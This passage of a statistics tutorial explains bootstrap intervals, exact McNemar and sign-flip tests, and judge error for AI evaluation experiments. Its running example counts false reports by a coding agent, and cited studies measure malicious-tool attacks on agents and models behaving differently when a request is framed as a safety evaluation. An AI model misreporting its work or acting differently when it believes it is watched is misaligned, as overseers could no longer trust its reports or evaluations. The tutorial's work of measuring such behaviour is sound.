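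The bootstrap is more useful when no simple formula exists, for instance when blocks differ in size or the quantity of interest is a risk ratio. Efron and Tibshirani (1986), in *Bootstrap Methods for Standard Errors, Confidence Intervals, and Other Measures of Statistical Accuracy*, extended it to prediction error, time series and regression models.

Resampling does not improve the estimate. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) points out that the resampled values centre on the observed estimate, not the true effect. In the deadline example, they centre on 20 points even if the true effect is 12.

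### The algorithm

For an experiment with *n* blocks:

1. Put every run in a table with its block, arm and outcome, and compute the risk difference.
2. Draw *n* blocks at random with replacement, so that the same block can come up more than once.
3. Copy all runs of each drawn block, from every arm and with every repeat, into a new table. If a block came up twice, copy its runs twice and treat the copies as two blocks.
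4. Compute the risk difference in the new table, with the same formula and weights as in step 1. The result is one replicate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are *B* replicates.
6. Sort the replicates. Their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the limits of the 95% interval.

The computer draws *n* blocks because the aim is to estimate the uncertainty of an experiment with *n* blocks. Drawing 120 tasks from the 60 would help with planning by showing how precise an experiment twice the size might be, but the resulting interval would be too narrow for the experiment with 60 tasks. If blocks differ in size, the number of runs varies between resamples, so step 4 divides by the number of runs in that resample.

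A smaller invented experiment shows one resample in full. It has five tasks, with two runs of each task in each arm. The computer draws tasks B, E, A, E and C:

| Task | False reports in 2 control runs | False reports in 2 intervention runs | Times drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the original data, the control arm has 3 false reports in 10 runs and the intervention arm has 6, a difference of +30 points. In the resample, task D is missing and task E counts twice. The control arm has 0 + 1 + 0 + (2 × 0) = 1 false report in 10 runs, and the intervention arm has 2 + 2 + 0 + (2 × 1) = 6. The replicate is 60% − 10% = +50 points. A second draw of D, C, D, B and A would give 5 false reports in the control arm and 6 in the intervention arm, for a replicate of +10 points. Ignoring the order of the draws, five blocks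 give only 126 different resamples, so a computer could list them all.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to a larger design in *VirtualTrialHarness*. They tested an AI agent that turns clinical study protocols into database queries. In one arm, the software selected written instructions to suit the agent's current step. In another, the agent searched the same documents itself. They ran each of 24 protocols twice per arm on each of three complex databases, for a total of 144 runs per arm. The agent produced a fully correct result in 137 runs with selected instructions and in 87 with search, a difference of 34.7 percentage points.

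Li and colleagues averaged the six runs of each protocol in each arm, took the difference between the arms, and resampled the 24 differences 10,000 times. Because every protocol has the same number of runs, this gives the same replicates as copying whole blocks. The 97.5% interval, with limits at the 1.25th and 98.75th percentiles, runs from 25.0 to 43.8 points. They used 97.5% because they divided the 5% error rate between the study's two main comparisons.

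### The interval for the 60 pairs

In the deadline example, each coding task is a block with one run per arm. Each draw has a 25% chance of picking a task that scores +1 (only the intervention run contains a false report), a 5% chance of picking one that scores −1, and a 70% chance of picking one that scores 0. A typical resample leaves out about 22 of the 60 tasks and includes some of the others two or three times.

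With so few possible scores, we can calculate the distribution of the replicates exactly, without random draws. Every replicate is a whole number of sixtieths, so the possible values are 1.7 points apart. About 1.5% of the distribution is at or below 5.0 points and 2.7% is at or below 6.7, so the 2.5th percentile is 6.7. About 97% is at or below 31.7 points and 98% is at or below 33.3, so the 97.5th percentile is 33.3. The 95% percentile interval is therefore 6.7 to 33.3 points, close to the 7.1 to 32.9 from the standard-error formula.

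This interval treats the tasks as unrelated. If they came in families, the computer would draw whole families instead.

### Resampling the arms separately

A common programming error is to draw 60 runs from the intervention arm and, independently, 60 from the control arm. Efron describes this method for two unrelated samples, where it is correct, but with matched runs it breaks the link between the two runs of a task. One resample might by chance contain many error-prone tasks in the intervention arm and few in the control arm, which could not happen in the real experiment.

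Resampling the arms separately widens the interval for the deadline data to between 3.3 and 36.7, about what 60 unrelated tasks in each arm would give. The estimate is still +20, so nothing in the output reveals the mistake. An analyst can check for it by running the code with identical outcomes in both arms. The difference should be zero in every resample, but it will vary around zero if the code draws the arms separately.

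The error usually makes intervals too wide, but makes them too narrow when the covariance between the arms is negative. Hesterberg's general rule is to resample the way the data were drawn. An experimenter who chose tasks and ran each one in both arms should therefore resample tasks.

### How many replicates

Two analysts who bootstrap the same data with different random numbers get slightly different limits. The size of this variation is the Monte Carlo error, and it shrinks as *B* grows. If the replicates follow a smooth, roughly normal distribution, each limit of a 95% interval has

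Monte Carlo error ≈ 2.7 × standard error / √B

The factor of 2.7 is large because few replicates lie near the limits. It grows for more extreme percentiles, to about 3.4 for the 97.5% intervals of Li and colleagues.

The formula is only approximate for the deadline data, because the limits move in steps of 1.7 points. In the exact distribution, 2.7% of the probability lies at or below 6.7 points, just over the 2.5% that defines the lower limit. With 1,000 replicates, the share at or below 6.7 will often fall below 2.5% by chance, which moves the lower limit up to 8.3.

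| Replicates | Monte Carlo error if the distribution were smooth | Chance that the lower limit comes out as 8.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 points | about 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.18 points | about 7% |
| 100,000 | 0.06 points | practically zero |

The jump matters if the minimum relevant effect lies between the two values. If an experimenter had fixed it at 7.5 points and required the whole interval to lie above it, the experiment would fail with a lower limit of 6.7 and pass with one of 8.3. At 1,000 replicates, the outcome would depend on the random numbers drawn. With a threshold of 10 points, the experiment would fail either way. When a limit lies within a step or two of the threshold, the analyst should raise *B* to 100,000 or calculate the distribution exactly.

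Setting a random seed lets other people reproduce the published limits, but it does not make the limits more accurate. An analyst who used 1,000 replicates with a seed that happened to give a limit of 8.3 would get 8.3 every time they reran the analysis.

Hesterberg recommends 10,000 replicates for routine use and more if the result is borderline. Older advice, which he attributes to Efron, was that 200 or even 25 replicates are enough for a standard error and 1,000 for an interval. That advice dates from a time of slow computers, and it compared the Monte Carlo error with the much larger uncertainty from the sample. Hesterberg objects that data are valuable and computing is cheap, so two people with the same data shouldn't reach noticeably different answers. His stricter standard is a 95% chance that the tail beyond a limit contains between 2.25% and 2.75% of the full bootstrap distribution.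 This requires

1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975/B) ≤ 0.0025

which gives a *B* of about 15,000.

Studies from 2026 are mostly in line with this advice. Li and colleagues used 10,000 replicates for their main comparison and 100,000 for a separate comparison with two other systems. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) also used 10,000, as did Wang and colleagues in their study of research proposals. For a risk difference, 100,000 replicates take seconds on an ordinary computer, so there is little reason to use fewer.

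Extra replicates add no new scenarios. With a million replicates the deadline interval would still run from 6.7 to 33.3.

### Other bootstrap intervals

The percentile interval is one of several ways to compute confidence limits from bootstrap replicates. Here θ is the estimate, SE is its standard error, and q(2.5) and q(97.5) are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the replicates.

| Interval | Lower limit | Upper limit |
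|---|---|---|
| Percentile | q(2.5) | q(97.5) |
| Basic | 2θ − q(97.5) | 2θ − q(2.5) |
| Studentized (bootstrap-t) | θ − t(97.5) × SE | θ − t(2.5) × SE |
| BCa | q at an adjusted lower level | q at an adjusted upper level |

The percentile interval gives equivalent answers on different scales. Hesterberg illustrates this with data in which people with high blood pressure were 2.1 times as likely to develop cardiovascular disease as people with low blood pressure. The percentile interval for this risk ratio is 1.31 to 3.70, and the limits of the interval for its logarithm are the logarithms of those numbers. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate lacks this property. For the ratio itself it runs from 0.89 to 3.31, which includes 1 (no effect), but for the logarithm it runs from 0.23 to 1.26, which excludes 0 (also no effect). With such an interval, an analyst could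 choose the scale that gave the preferred answer.

The basic interval assumes that replicates differ from the estimate in the same way that the estimate differs from the true effect. It reflects the percentile interval about the estimate, so a long upper tail in the replicates makes the interval extend further below the estimate. This corrects a constant bias in the estimate. However, when the data are skewed, the interval extends further on the wrong side, and Hesterberg advises against using it in practice.

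For the studentized interval, the analyst also computes a standard error within each resample and records

t* = (replicate − estimate) / standard error in that resample

In the table above, t(2.5) and t(97.5) are percentiles of t*. The interval allows for skewness and for uncertainty in the estimated standard error, but it requires computing a standard error in each resample. Where no formula for the standard error exists, the analyst has to bootstrap every resample, and 10,000 resamples with 100 inner resamples each require about a million computations.

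BCa stands for "bias-corrected and accelerated". It reads the limits from the same sorted replicates but moves away from the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles:

adjusted level = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

Here *z* is −1.96 for the lower limit and +1.96 for the upper, and Φ converts a normal score into a probability. The bias correction z₀ is the normal score of the share of replicates below the estimate, and equals zero if that share is exactly half. The acceleration *a* allows for a standard error that changes with the size of the true effect. For an average of pair scores *d* with mean d̄:

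a = Σ(d − d̄)³ / ( 6 × [Σ(d − d̄)²]^1.5 )

When both are zero, BCa reduces to the percentile interval.

In the deadline example, z₀ and *a* are each about 0.006, and the choice hardly matters. The percentile, basic and BCa intervals all run from 6.7 to 33.3, and the studentized interval from about 7 to 34. The methods separate when a behaviour is rare. Suppose that only 3 of the 60 intervention runs and none of the control runs had contained a false report, an estimate of +5 points:

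| Interval | Deadline example (15 against 3) | Rare behaviour (3 against 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 6.7 to 33.3 | 0 to 11.7 |
| Basic | 6.7 to 33.3 | −1.7 to 10.0 |
| BCa | 6.7 to 33.3 | 1.7 to 13.3 |
| Studentized | about 7 to 34 | undefined in 4.6% of resamples |

The replicates for the rare behaviour have a long upper tail, and BCa moves both limits upwards to allow for it. The studentized method fails because some resamples contain none of the three false reports, which makes their standard error zero. But three discordant pairs are too few for any of these intervals to be reliable. The BCa interval excludes zero, while the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 25% for a split of 3 against 0. BCa also depends on how ties are counted. In the table, each replicate equal to the estimate counts as half below it. Counting only replicates strictly below the estimate would give a BCa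 interval of 0 to 10.0 for the rare behaviour.

The corrections help with larger samples. *Bootstrap confidence intervals* (DiCiccio and Efron, 1996) surveys BCa, the studentized interval and two related methods, all designed to improve on the accuracy of standard intervals by an order of magnitude. In Hesterberg's simulations with a strongly skewed population, the studentized interval needed about 100 observations to bring the error rate on each side within 10% of its intended value. The percentile interval needed about 2,400 and the basic interval more than 8,000.

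Risk differences from matched pairs are usually much less skewed than that population, unless the behaviour is very rare or very common. The percentile interval is a reasonable default for them, and checking it against the BCa interval takes little extra computation. If the two intervals differ by more than a step or so, the data are probably too skewed or too few for the percentile interval.

### Bootstrap p-values

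A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the intervention had no effect. The replicates do not directly describe that situation, because they centre on the observed estimate. For the same reason, the share of replicates at least as large as the observed estimate is close to half for almost any data, whether the effect is large or absent. In the deadline example, about 55% of replicates are at least as large as the observed 20 points.

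One remedy is to centre the replicates around zero by subtracting the estimate from each. The p-value is then the share of centred replicates at least 20 points from zero in either direction, about 0.35% in the deadline example. Another remedy is to count how many of the uncentred replicates fall on the opposite side of zero from the estimate. Here, 0.15% of replicates are zero or below, and doubling this for a two-sided test gives 0.3%. This version matches the percentile interval, so apart from ties and rounding, the p-value is below 5% when the 95% interval excludes zero. The two remedies agree closely when the replicates are symmetric but can disagree when they are skewed.

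Chen and colleagues used the uncentred version to study whether email assistants complete less work when a user rephrases a request without changing what it asks for. On 50 multi-turn conversations, hinting at a request instead of stating it lowered the success rate by 22.4 percentage points from 52.7%, with a p-value below 0.1%. Each condition had three runs per conversation, so the paired differences could be fractional, which the bootstrap over conversations allows. For a separate set of 400 questions with one run per condition, they used the exact McNemar test instead.

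If no replicate crosses zero, the p-value isn't zero. For permutation tests, which shuffle the labels of the arms, Hesterberg adds 1 to both the count and the number of resamples. The same formula is a sensible convention here:

one-sided p = (replicates at or beyond zero + 1) / (B + 1)

With 10,000 replicates and none beyond zero, the two-sided value is 2/10,001, or about 0.02%.

Neither remedy recreates an experiment without an effect. Subtracting 0.20 from each pair's score would produce values such as 0.80 and −1.20, which are impossible for a pair of runs. Hesterberg prefers to keep the original observations and draw them with unequal probabilities, chosen so that the average effect is zero. With matched arms, a simpler method is to swap the labels "intervention" and "control" at random within each pair and recompute the difference many times. This works because the labels would be interchangeable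 if the deadline sentence had no effect on any task. With one run per arm, this reproduces the exact McNemar test, whose p-value of about 0.8% is more conservative than the bootstrap's 0.3%. With larger blocks, the analyst swaps the labels of a whole block together.

Swapping labels can test only whether the effect is zero, not whether it exceeds 10 points, because the two arms would not be interchangeable if the true effect were 10. The bootstrap can address the second question by counting replicates at or below 10 instead of at or below zero.

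## When the interval is too narrow or leaves error out

The interval of 6.7 to 33.3 points in the deadline example comes from 60 unrelated tasks, 18 of them with discordant pairs. With that much data, other standard methods give nearly the same limits. With fewer blocks or fewer discordant pairs, the percentile interval can be too narrow or shrink to a single value. The interval also doesn't account for some errors, no matter how many blocks the experimenter runs.

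### Few blocks

Coverage is the share of repeated experiments whose interval contains the true effect. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but a percentile interval from few blocks has less.

Part of the shortfall arises because resamples vary around the average of the observed blocks, and the observed blocks lie closer to their own average than to the population average. For *n* blocks, the replicates therefore have a standard deviation of only √((n − 1)/n) times the usual standard error. The rest arises because the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a normal distribution lie 1.96 standard errors from its centre, which is far enough only if the standard error is known. When it has to be estimated from the same few blocks, the right multiplier comes from the t distribution and is larger, 2.20 for 12 blocks. For 12 blocks:

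percentile width / t width = √(11/12) × 1.96/2.20 = 0.957 × 0.891 = 0.85

The percentile interval is thus about 15% narrower than the t interval. If the block averages follow a normal distribution, the coverage can be calculated exactly:

| Blocks | Percentile interval narrower than t interval by | Coverage of a 95% percentile interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 84.6% |
| 12 | 15% | 91.3% |
| 20 | 9% | 92.9% |
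| 30 | 6% | 93.6% |
| 60 | 3% | 94.3% |

Skewed block averages, or blocks of very different sizes, usually lower the coverage further.

The difference can matter for the 12 families of coding tasks, where the standard error was 9.8 points. A percentile interval would run from about 1.7 to 38.3 points, while a t interval would run from −1.5 to 41.5 and so include zero.

The simplest remedy is to compute one difference per block and use the t interval. An analyst who wants to keep the bootstrap can read more extreme percentiles from the same replicates, the 1.1th and 98.9th for 12 blocks. Hesterberg calls this an expanded percentile interval. Recomputing the result without each block in turn also shows whether it depends on a single block. When Kotawala left out the 14 MMLU-Pro subjects one at a time, the number of unresolved model comparisons stayed at six in 11 cases and fell to five in the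 other three.

The most serious mistake is to use too small a unit, which makes a few blocks look like many. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, studied Agent Security Bench, which has 400 test cases, 40 from each of ten scenarios. In each case, an attacker tries to make an agent call a malicious tool. Listing the tools in alphabetical instead of reverse order raised the attack success rate of one agent, Mistral-Nemo-12B, by 6.6 points. The attack succeeded only under alphabetical order in 33 cases and only under reverse order in 7. The corrected p-value was 0.02% with cases as the unit, but 41% with scenarios as the unit. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rise was 18.8 points and was significant with either unit.

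### Few disagreements

If only 5 of the 60 coding tasks had given discordant pairs, all with the false report in the intervention run, the estimate would be +8.3 points. A resample would have a difference of zero only if it contained none of those five tasks, which has a probability of (55/60)^60, or 0.54%. Since this is below 2.5%, the lower limit of the percentile interval would be above zero. The interval would be 1.7 to 16.7 points.

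For the exact McNemar test, the five discordant pairs are like five coin tosses. The probability that all five go the same way, in either direction, is 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625, so the result is not significant at the 5% level.

The two methods disagree because the resamples can contain only the kinds of pair that occurred in the data. No pair went in the opposite direction, so no replicate can be negative, even though such pairs may exist in the population. Four discordant pairs in one direction are enough to move the bootstrap limit above zero, while the exact test needs six to reach significance. Other versions of McNemar's test lie in between:

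| Method | Two-sided p-value for 5 against 0 |
|---|---|
| Exact McNemar | 6.3% |
| Mid-p McNemar (gives the observed split half weight) | 3.1% |
| Standard McNemar (normal approximation) | 2.5% |
| Bootstrap (twice the share of replicates at zero) | 1.1% |

The exact test is too cautious on average because it keeps the false-positive rate below 5% for every possible number of discordant pairs. Suppose that one pair in 12 disagrees and that the two directions are equally common. In repeated experiments with 60 such pairs, the exact test would give a significant result only about 1% of the time, while the bootstrap interval would exclude zero about 5% of the time, as intended. The bootstrap has a false-positive rate of 12.5% in experiments with exactly four discordant pairs, but lower rates in other experiments offset this. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 pairs, the power of the exact test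 fell up to 10 points short of the intended 80%, while the power of the bootstrap stayed within about 5 points of it.

In two comparisons from *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026), the bootstrap interval excluded zero but the exact p-value was above 5%. A process reward model scores each step of a mathematical solution, and software combines the scores to pick the best of 32 candidate solutions. Zheng deleted a step from one candidate and compared how often the choice changed when the software multiplied the scores and when it took their geometric mean. With a Qwen reward model on 397 problems from the GSM8K benchmark, the choice changed only under multiplication on five problems and only under the geometric mean on none. The difference was 1.26 percentage points, with a bootstrap interval from 0.25 to 2.52 and an exact p-value of 0.0625. The p-value would be the same with 60 problems, because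 the exact test uses only the problems where the choice changed under one method but not the other. On 302 harder problems, the split was 7 against 1, with an interval from 0.33 to 3.97 and an exact p-value of 0.0703.

Zheng reports both results and describes the effects as small positive estimates whose uncertainty depends on the method. In the full study, the intervals for all 14 combinations of reward model and benchmark lie above zero, but only 11 of the exact tests are significant. Part of that gap arises because Zheng corrected the tests for multiple comparisons but not the intervals.

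Tests can also disagree on large data sets when a result is close to the significance threshold. One of Kotawala's comparisons has 10,042 questions and a gap of 0.46 points. The standard McNemar test gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives p = 0.054. The bootstrap interval includes zero, so it agrees with the exact test.

Chen and colleagues used the exact test only for single runs and the bootstrap only for averaged ones, so nobody could pick the more favourable of two p-values. A sensible rule for yes-or-no pairs is to name the main method in advance, always report the discordant counts, and rely on the exact test if there are fewer than about ten discordant pairs. If the two methods disagree, there are too few data to settle the question.

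### Sign-flip tests for whole blocks

The exact McNemar test requires independent pairs with one run per arm. For larger blocks, a sign-flip test serves the same purpose. It swaps the labels of the two arms one whole block at a time, and each swap reverses the sign of that block's difference. The p-value is the share of sign combinations whose average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

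The test is valid if the blocks are independent and, when there is no effect, the differences are symmetric, meaning that a difference of any given size is equally likely to be positive or negative. This symmetry holds if the intervention has no effect on any task and the runs in the two arms are otherwise interchangeable. It can fail if the intervention has effects that cancel on average. For example, a deadline sentence that raised false reports by 55 points in one family and lowered them by 5 points in each of 11 others would have an average effect of zero, but the differences would not be symmetric. A small p-value therefore shows that the intervention does something, but it is weaker evidence about the average effect when the effects are unequal.

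With *k* blocks with non-zero differences, the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 2/2^k. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) reached this limit when testing short instructions that software gives to an agent in situations that led to failures in earlier runs. One instruction tells the agent to restart a server so that it keeps running after the agent finishes. On seven tasks with three attempts each, this instruction raised successes from 7 to 19 out of 21. Five tasks improved and two did not change, so the p-value was 2/32, or 0.063. A bootstrap interval would still lie well above zero, because all the differences are zero or positive and a resample would miss all five improved tasks only about once in 6,400 draws.

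The main experiment in *FIRE* used 14 tasks, with two attempts per task in each arm. Agents succeeded in 17 of 28 attempts with the real instructions and in 10 of 28 with a sham, a generic message shown at the same moments. The 25-percentage-point difference has a bootstrap interval from 7.1 to 46.4 and a sign-flip p-value of 0.061. *FIRE* compared the real instructions with four alternatives on these tasks. Three of the intervals exclude zero, but only one p-value is below 5%. Agarwal and Jain note that the two methods can disagree in small samples, and they call the main effect large but not settled. Their caution seems right, because a percentile interval from 14 tasks is about 13% narrower than a t interval.

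A few blocks can still give a clear result if the effect has the same direction in all of them. Bounite and Iklassov tested a defence that repeats the user's task after every tool result, using eight random orderings of the tools in each of 400 cases. The defence lowered the attack success rate under all eight orderings, by 4.8 points on average. The p-value is 2/2^8, or 0.8%, which they doubled to 1.6% because they ran two such tests. Since the units were orderings, the result applies to these 400 cases under other orderings, not to new cases.

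### No disagreements

If both runs give the same result on all 60 tasks, every pair has a difference of zero, and so does every resample. The percentile interval is then [0, 0], which wrongly suggests that the experimenter knows the effect exactly. More replicates do not help, and neither does BCa or the studentized interval.

The data still limit how common disagreement can be. If a share *u* of all pairs in the population were discordant, 60 random pairs would all agree with probability (1 − u)^60. Setting this to 5% gives

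u = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

The true discordance rate is therefore at most 4.9% with one-sided 95% confidence. The risk difference cannot be larger than the discordance rate in either direction, so it lies within 4.9 points of zero with the same confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of pairs is a common shortcut for the upper limit on the discordance rate, and gives 5% here.

The bound assumes independent pairs. If the 60 tasks came from 12 families, the safe calculation uses 12 in place of 60 and gives a bound of 22%, so up to 22% of families could contain tasks on which the runs disagree. If the outcomes on all tasks in those families changed in the same direction, the effect could be as large as 22 points.

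A score interval gives a two-sided range without collapsing. It contains every possible risk difference δ that a test would not reject, and it recalculates the standard error for each δ. In Tango's version for paired proportions, with *b* pairs where only the intervention run shows the behaviour and *c* where only the control run does, δ is in the interval if

(b − c − nδ)² ≤ 1.96² × n × [2q + δ(1 − δ)]

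Here *q* is the estimated probability of a pair in which only the control run shows the behaviour, assuming that the true difference is δ:

q = (√(B² − 4AC) − B) / (2A), with A = 2n, B = (2n − b + c)δ − b − c and C = −cδ(1 − δ)

A computer can try values of δ in small steps to find the limits. With no discordant pairs, they simplify to ±1.96²/(n + 1.96²).

| Discordant pairs out of 60 | Percentile interval (points) | Score interval (points) |
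|---|---|---|
| 15 against 3 (deadline example) | 6.7 to 33.3 | 6.8 to 33.5 |
| 5 against 0 | 1.7 to 16.7 | 1.8 to 18.1 |
| 3 against 0 | 0 to 11.7 | −1.3 to 13.7 |
| 0 against 0 | 0 to 0 | −6.0 to 6.0 |

The score interval solves the problem of zero disagreements, but it still conflicts with the exact McNemar test when disagreements split 5 to 0, because at δ = 0 it is equivalent to the standard McNemar test. It also requires independent pairs.

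### Unstable standard errors

The studentized bootstrap, which divides each replicate's deviation by its own standard error, can fail before the behaviour disappears. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* compared OLMo-3 before and after post-training, partly to test whether post-training changed the effect of describing a request as part of a safety evaluation. For harmful answers, a logistic regression gave a change of −0.99 in log-odds with p = 0.025, but the studentized bootstrap over the 20 items gave p = 0.18.

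The estimate hardly changed between resamples. It was negative in 99.5% of them, with a median of −1.07. The problem was the standard errors, because some resamples had almost no harmful answers, and in those the standard error became very large or the regression failed. The post-trained model gave only 48 harmful answers in 840 responses, 29 of them on a single item that about 36% of resamples leave out. The analysis dropped the 26 of 1,000 resamples in which the regression failed, although these were probably among those with the fewest harmful answers.

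The study treats p = 0.025 as its main result for harmful answers, which is debatable because the regression's standard errors also rely on having many items, and 20 is not many. A simpler analysis skips the regression and computes one risk difference per item. For the post-trained model alone, the evaluation wording lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.6 points compared with wording that described a live user. Six items moved in that direction, none in the other, and 14 were tied. An exact test on the directions gives p = 2/64, or about 3%. This test addresses a narrower question, but its validity does not depend on an unstable standard error.

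### Checks with a known answer

An experimenter can test the whole analysis on comparisons whose true effect is known. One kind is a null pair, which compares a system with itself, so any difference is noise. Another is a planted effect, an artificial change of known size that the analysis should detect.

Agent Security Bench lists an agent's tools in an order that depends on a random seed, which changes each time the program starts. Bounite and Iklassov compared runs of the same undefended agent with different seeds. On average over seven agents, the variance of the attack success rate was 1.7 times what independent cases would produce. Only 1.6% of 20,000 simulations with independent cases gave a ratio that high. For this noise, a standard error that assumes independence would therefore be about 23% too small, and a nominal 95% interval would have only about 87% coverage. The ratio was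 probably high because one seed sets the tool order in all 400 cases. It fell to 0.9 when each case had its own random order.

For the planted effects, they took 12 runs of one undefended agent, assigned six at random to each arm, and made a random set of attacks fail in every run of one arm. They repeated this 2,000 times and compared two tests. The first was a randomization test, which reassigns whole runs to the two arms, and the second was a McNemar test on one run per arm:

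| Planted effect | Detected by randomization test (six runs per arm) | Detected by McNemar test (one run per arm) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 100% | 29.5% |
| 2 points | 74.5% | 12.8% |

When no effect was planted, neither test reported one in more than 4.5% of the repetitions. The randomization test had six times as much data, so the table does not show that it is better for a given budget. All repetitions came from the same 12 runs, and Bounite and Iklassov regard the rates only as illustrations.

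The same checks would work for the deadline example:

1. Run the control prompt twice on each of the 60 tasks and label one run of each pair "intervention" at random.
2. Compute the bootstrap interval, then repeat the labelling and the calculation many times. The interval should exclude zero about 5% of the time. If the tasks come in families, swap the labels of a whole family together, because swapping single pairs would hide the dependence.
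3. In the arm labelled "intervention", change 12 randomly chosen honest reports to false ones, which adds 20 points. About 95% of the intervals should contain 20.

### Errors that resampling cannot show

The bootstrap measures how much results vary from one block to another. An error that affects every block of an arm in the same way does not appear in that variation, so the interval can be narrow and centred on the wrong value.

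Many studies use a second language model as a judge to decide whether each run shows the behaviour. The judge's sensitivity is the share of runs with the behaviour that it flags, and its specificity is the share of runs without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged. If the true risk is *p*, then

observed risk = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If the judge makes errors at the same rates in both arms, subtracting one arm from the other gives

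observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity had labelled the deadline runs. The factor is 0.85, so an observed difference of 20 points corresponds to a true difference of about 23.5. The corrected interval runs from 7.8 to 39.2 points if sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. If they come from a hand-labelled sample, the analyst should resample that sample too. Error rates that are the same in both conditions bias the estimate towards zero, and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 would hide any effect.

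Unequal error rates can make an effect appear when there is none. Suppose the true risk is 25% and sensitivity is 90% in both arms, but the deadline sentence makes honest reports sound hurried, so specificity falls from 95% in the control arm to 85% in the intervention arm. The observed risks are then 26.3% and 33.8%, a difference of 7.5 points. Adding more tasks would narrow the interval around 7.5 points without removing this bias.

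A scoring rule can introduce the same error without a judge. Agent Security Bench counts a run that crashes as a failed attack. One defence, which puts markers around the user's task, made the software for Mistral-Nemo-12B reject 64 to 71 of the 400 cases, compared with 4 without it. The benchmark's attack success rates were nearly equal, at 30.0% with the defence and 30.5% without it. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, Bounite and Iklassov found that the defence raised the rate from 30.3% to 35.6%.

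Hiding the arm from the judge removes one source of unequal errors. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, the judge saw the request and the answer but not the sentence about an evaluation or a live user, yet the results still depended on the choice of judge. A second judge, Llama Guard, at first marked 45% of empty answers as unsafe, and the study had to override those labels. Agreement between the two judges ranged from −0.24 to 0.42 across the models, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three of four other post-trained models differed significantly from OLMo-3 in how the evaluation wording affected harmful answers when the first judge scored them, but only one did with Llama Guard. The judges also applied different definitions, with Llama Guard sometimes flagging refusals that merely mentioned a dangerous topic. The best safeguard is to have people who don't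 know the arm label a random sample of runs from each, and to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for the two arms.

An interval also leaves out error if the intervention was tuned on the test data and the interval doesn't account for that selection. Suppose an experimenter tries ten versions of a prompt line on the 60 tasks, none has any effect, and the ten estimates are independent with a standard error of 6.6 points. The best version will appear to have an effect of about 10 points on average, and the chance that at least one interval lies above zero is about 22%. The experimenter can correct for this by testing the chosen version on new tasks or by repeating the entire selection within each resample.

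Agarwal and Jain only partly separated development from testing. They wrote their instructions after studying failures on a benchmark and evaluated 13 configurations before fixing the final set. The main experiment used new runs, but its tasks came from the same benchmark. As they acknowledge, the results therefore support a claim about tasks of this kind, not about new ones. Both co-founded the company that sells the underlying software, which is another reason to want an independent test on new tasks.

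The model behind a provider's interface can change during an experiment. If an update raised the risk of false reports by 8 points, and all intervention runs took place after it, the estimate would be 8 points too high whether the experiment used 60 tasks or 6,000. Bounite and Iklassov found that, even without an announced update, two copies of the same model with identical settings gave different verdicts in up to 116 of 397 cases. Repeating identical runs through a commercial interface changed 13.8% of verdicts for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon. Such changes do little harm if they are random and unrelated to the arm, but they bias the estimate if one arm runs mainly on one copy or in one period.

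The main experiment in *FIRE* shows how easily this can happen. Request limits interrupted the second round of runs. The arm without instructions kept 25 of its 30 original runs, while the real and sham arms consisted entirely of later replacements. Nearly all of those replacements came from the same batch, so changes over time should have little effect on the comparison between the real and sham instructions. They are more likely to affect the comparison with the arm without instructions. Besides alternating the arms, an experimenter can repeat some control runs at the end. If their rate differs from the earlier control rate by more than chance would explain, the model or its surroundings have probably changed, and comparisons between runs from different periods are unreliable.

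## The minimum relevant effect and how to set it

An interval that excludes zero shows that an intervention changes a behaviour, but the change may be too small to matter. With enough runs, the interval around any real effect will exclude zero. Suppose the deadline sentence raised false reports by only 1 percentage point, with 30% of pairs discordant as in the original example. With 20,000 unrelated tasks, the 95% interval would be about 0.2 to 1.8 points. With too few runs, the interval can include zero even when an effect of the estimated size would be serious. An estimate of 20 points from 12 tasks, for example, would have an interval of about −9 to +49 points.

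The minimum relevant effect is the smallest risk difference that would matter for the question asked. If the experimenter sets it at 10 points, a rise of 1 point is too small to matter, however narrow its interval. An interval from −9 to +49 doesn't settle whether the effect is large enough to matter, because it contains values on both sides of 10. Each minimum applies to one behaviour, one population and one direction. For example, a developer might remove a sentence from a prompt only if it raised false reports by at least 10 points, but add one if it lowered them by at least 3.

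### Origins in psychology and medicine

Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, trace the idea in psychology to complaints that researchers treated any statistically significant effect as meaningful. Serlin and Lapsley proposed a "good-enough" value in 1985, and Murphy and Myors introduced minimum-effect tests to psychologists in 1999. An ordinary test checks whether an effect differs from zero, while a minimum-effect test checks whether it exceeds a value chosen in advance. Psychologists call this value the smallest effect size of interest. Riesthuis and Cribbie give the example of a study of alcohol and eyewitness memory. If one correctly remembered detail is the smallest difference that could matter in a legal case, the researchers test whether alcohol reduces the number of details witnesses correctly remember by more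 than one on average.

In medicine, the minimal important difference is the smallest change in a score that patients would notice and value. Researchers often estimate it by asking patients whether they feel better. If patients who say they feel "a little better" have improved by an average of 10 points on a pain scale, 10 points is a natural candidate. This method is called anchor-based because it ties the score to a judgement that people can make directly.

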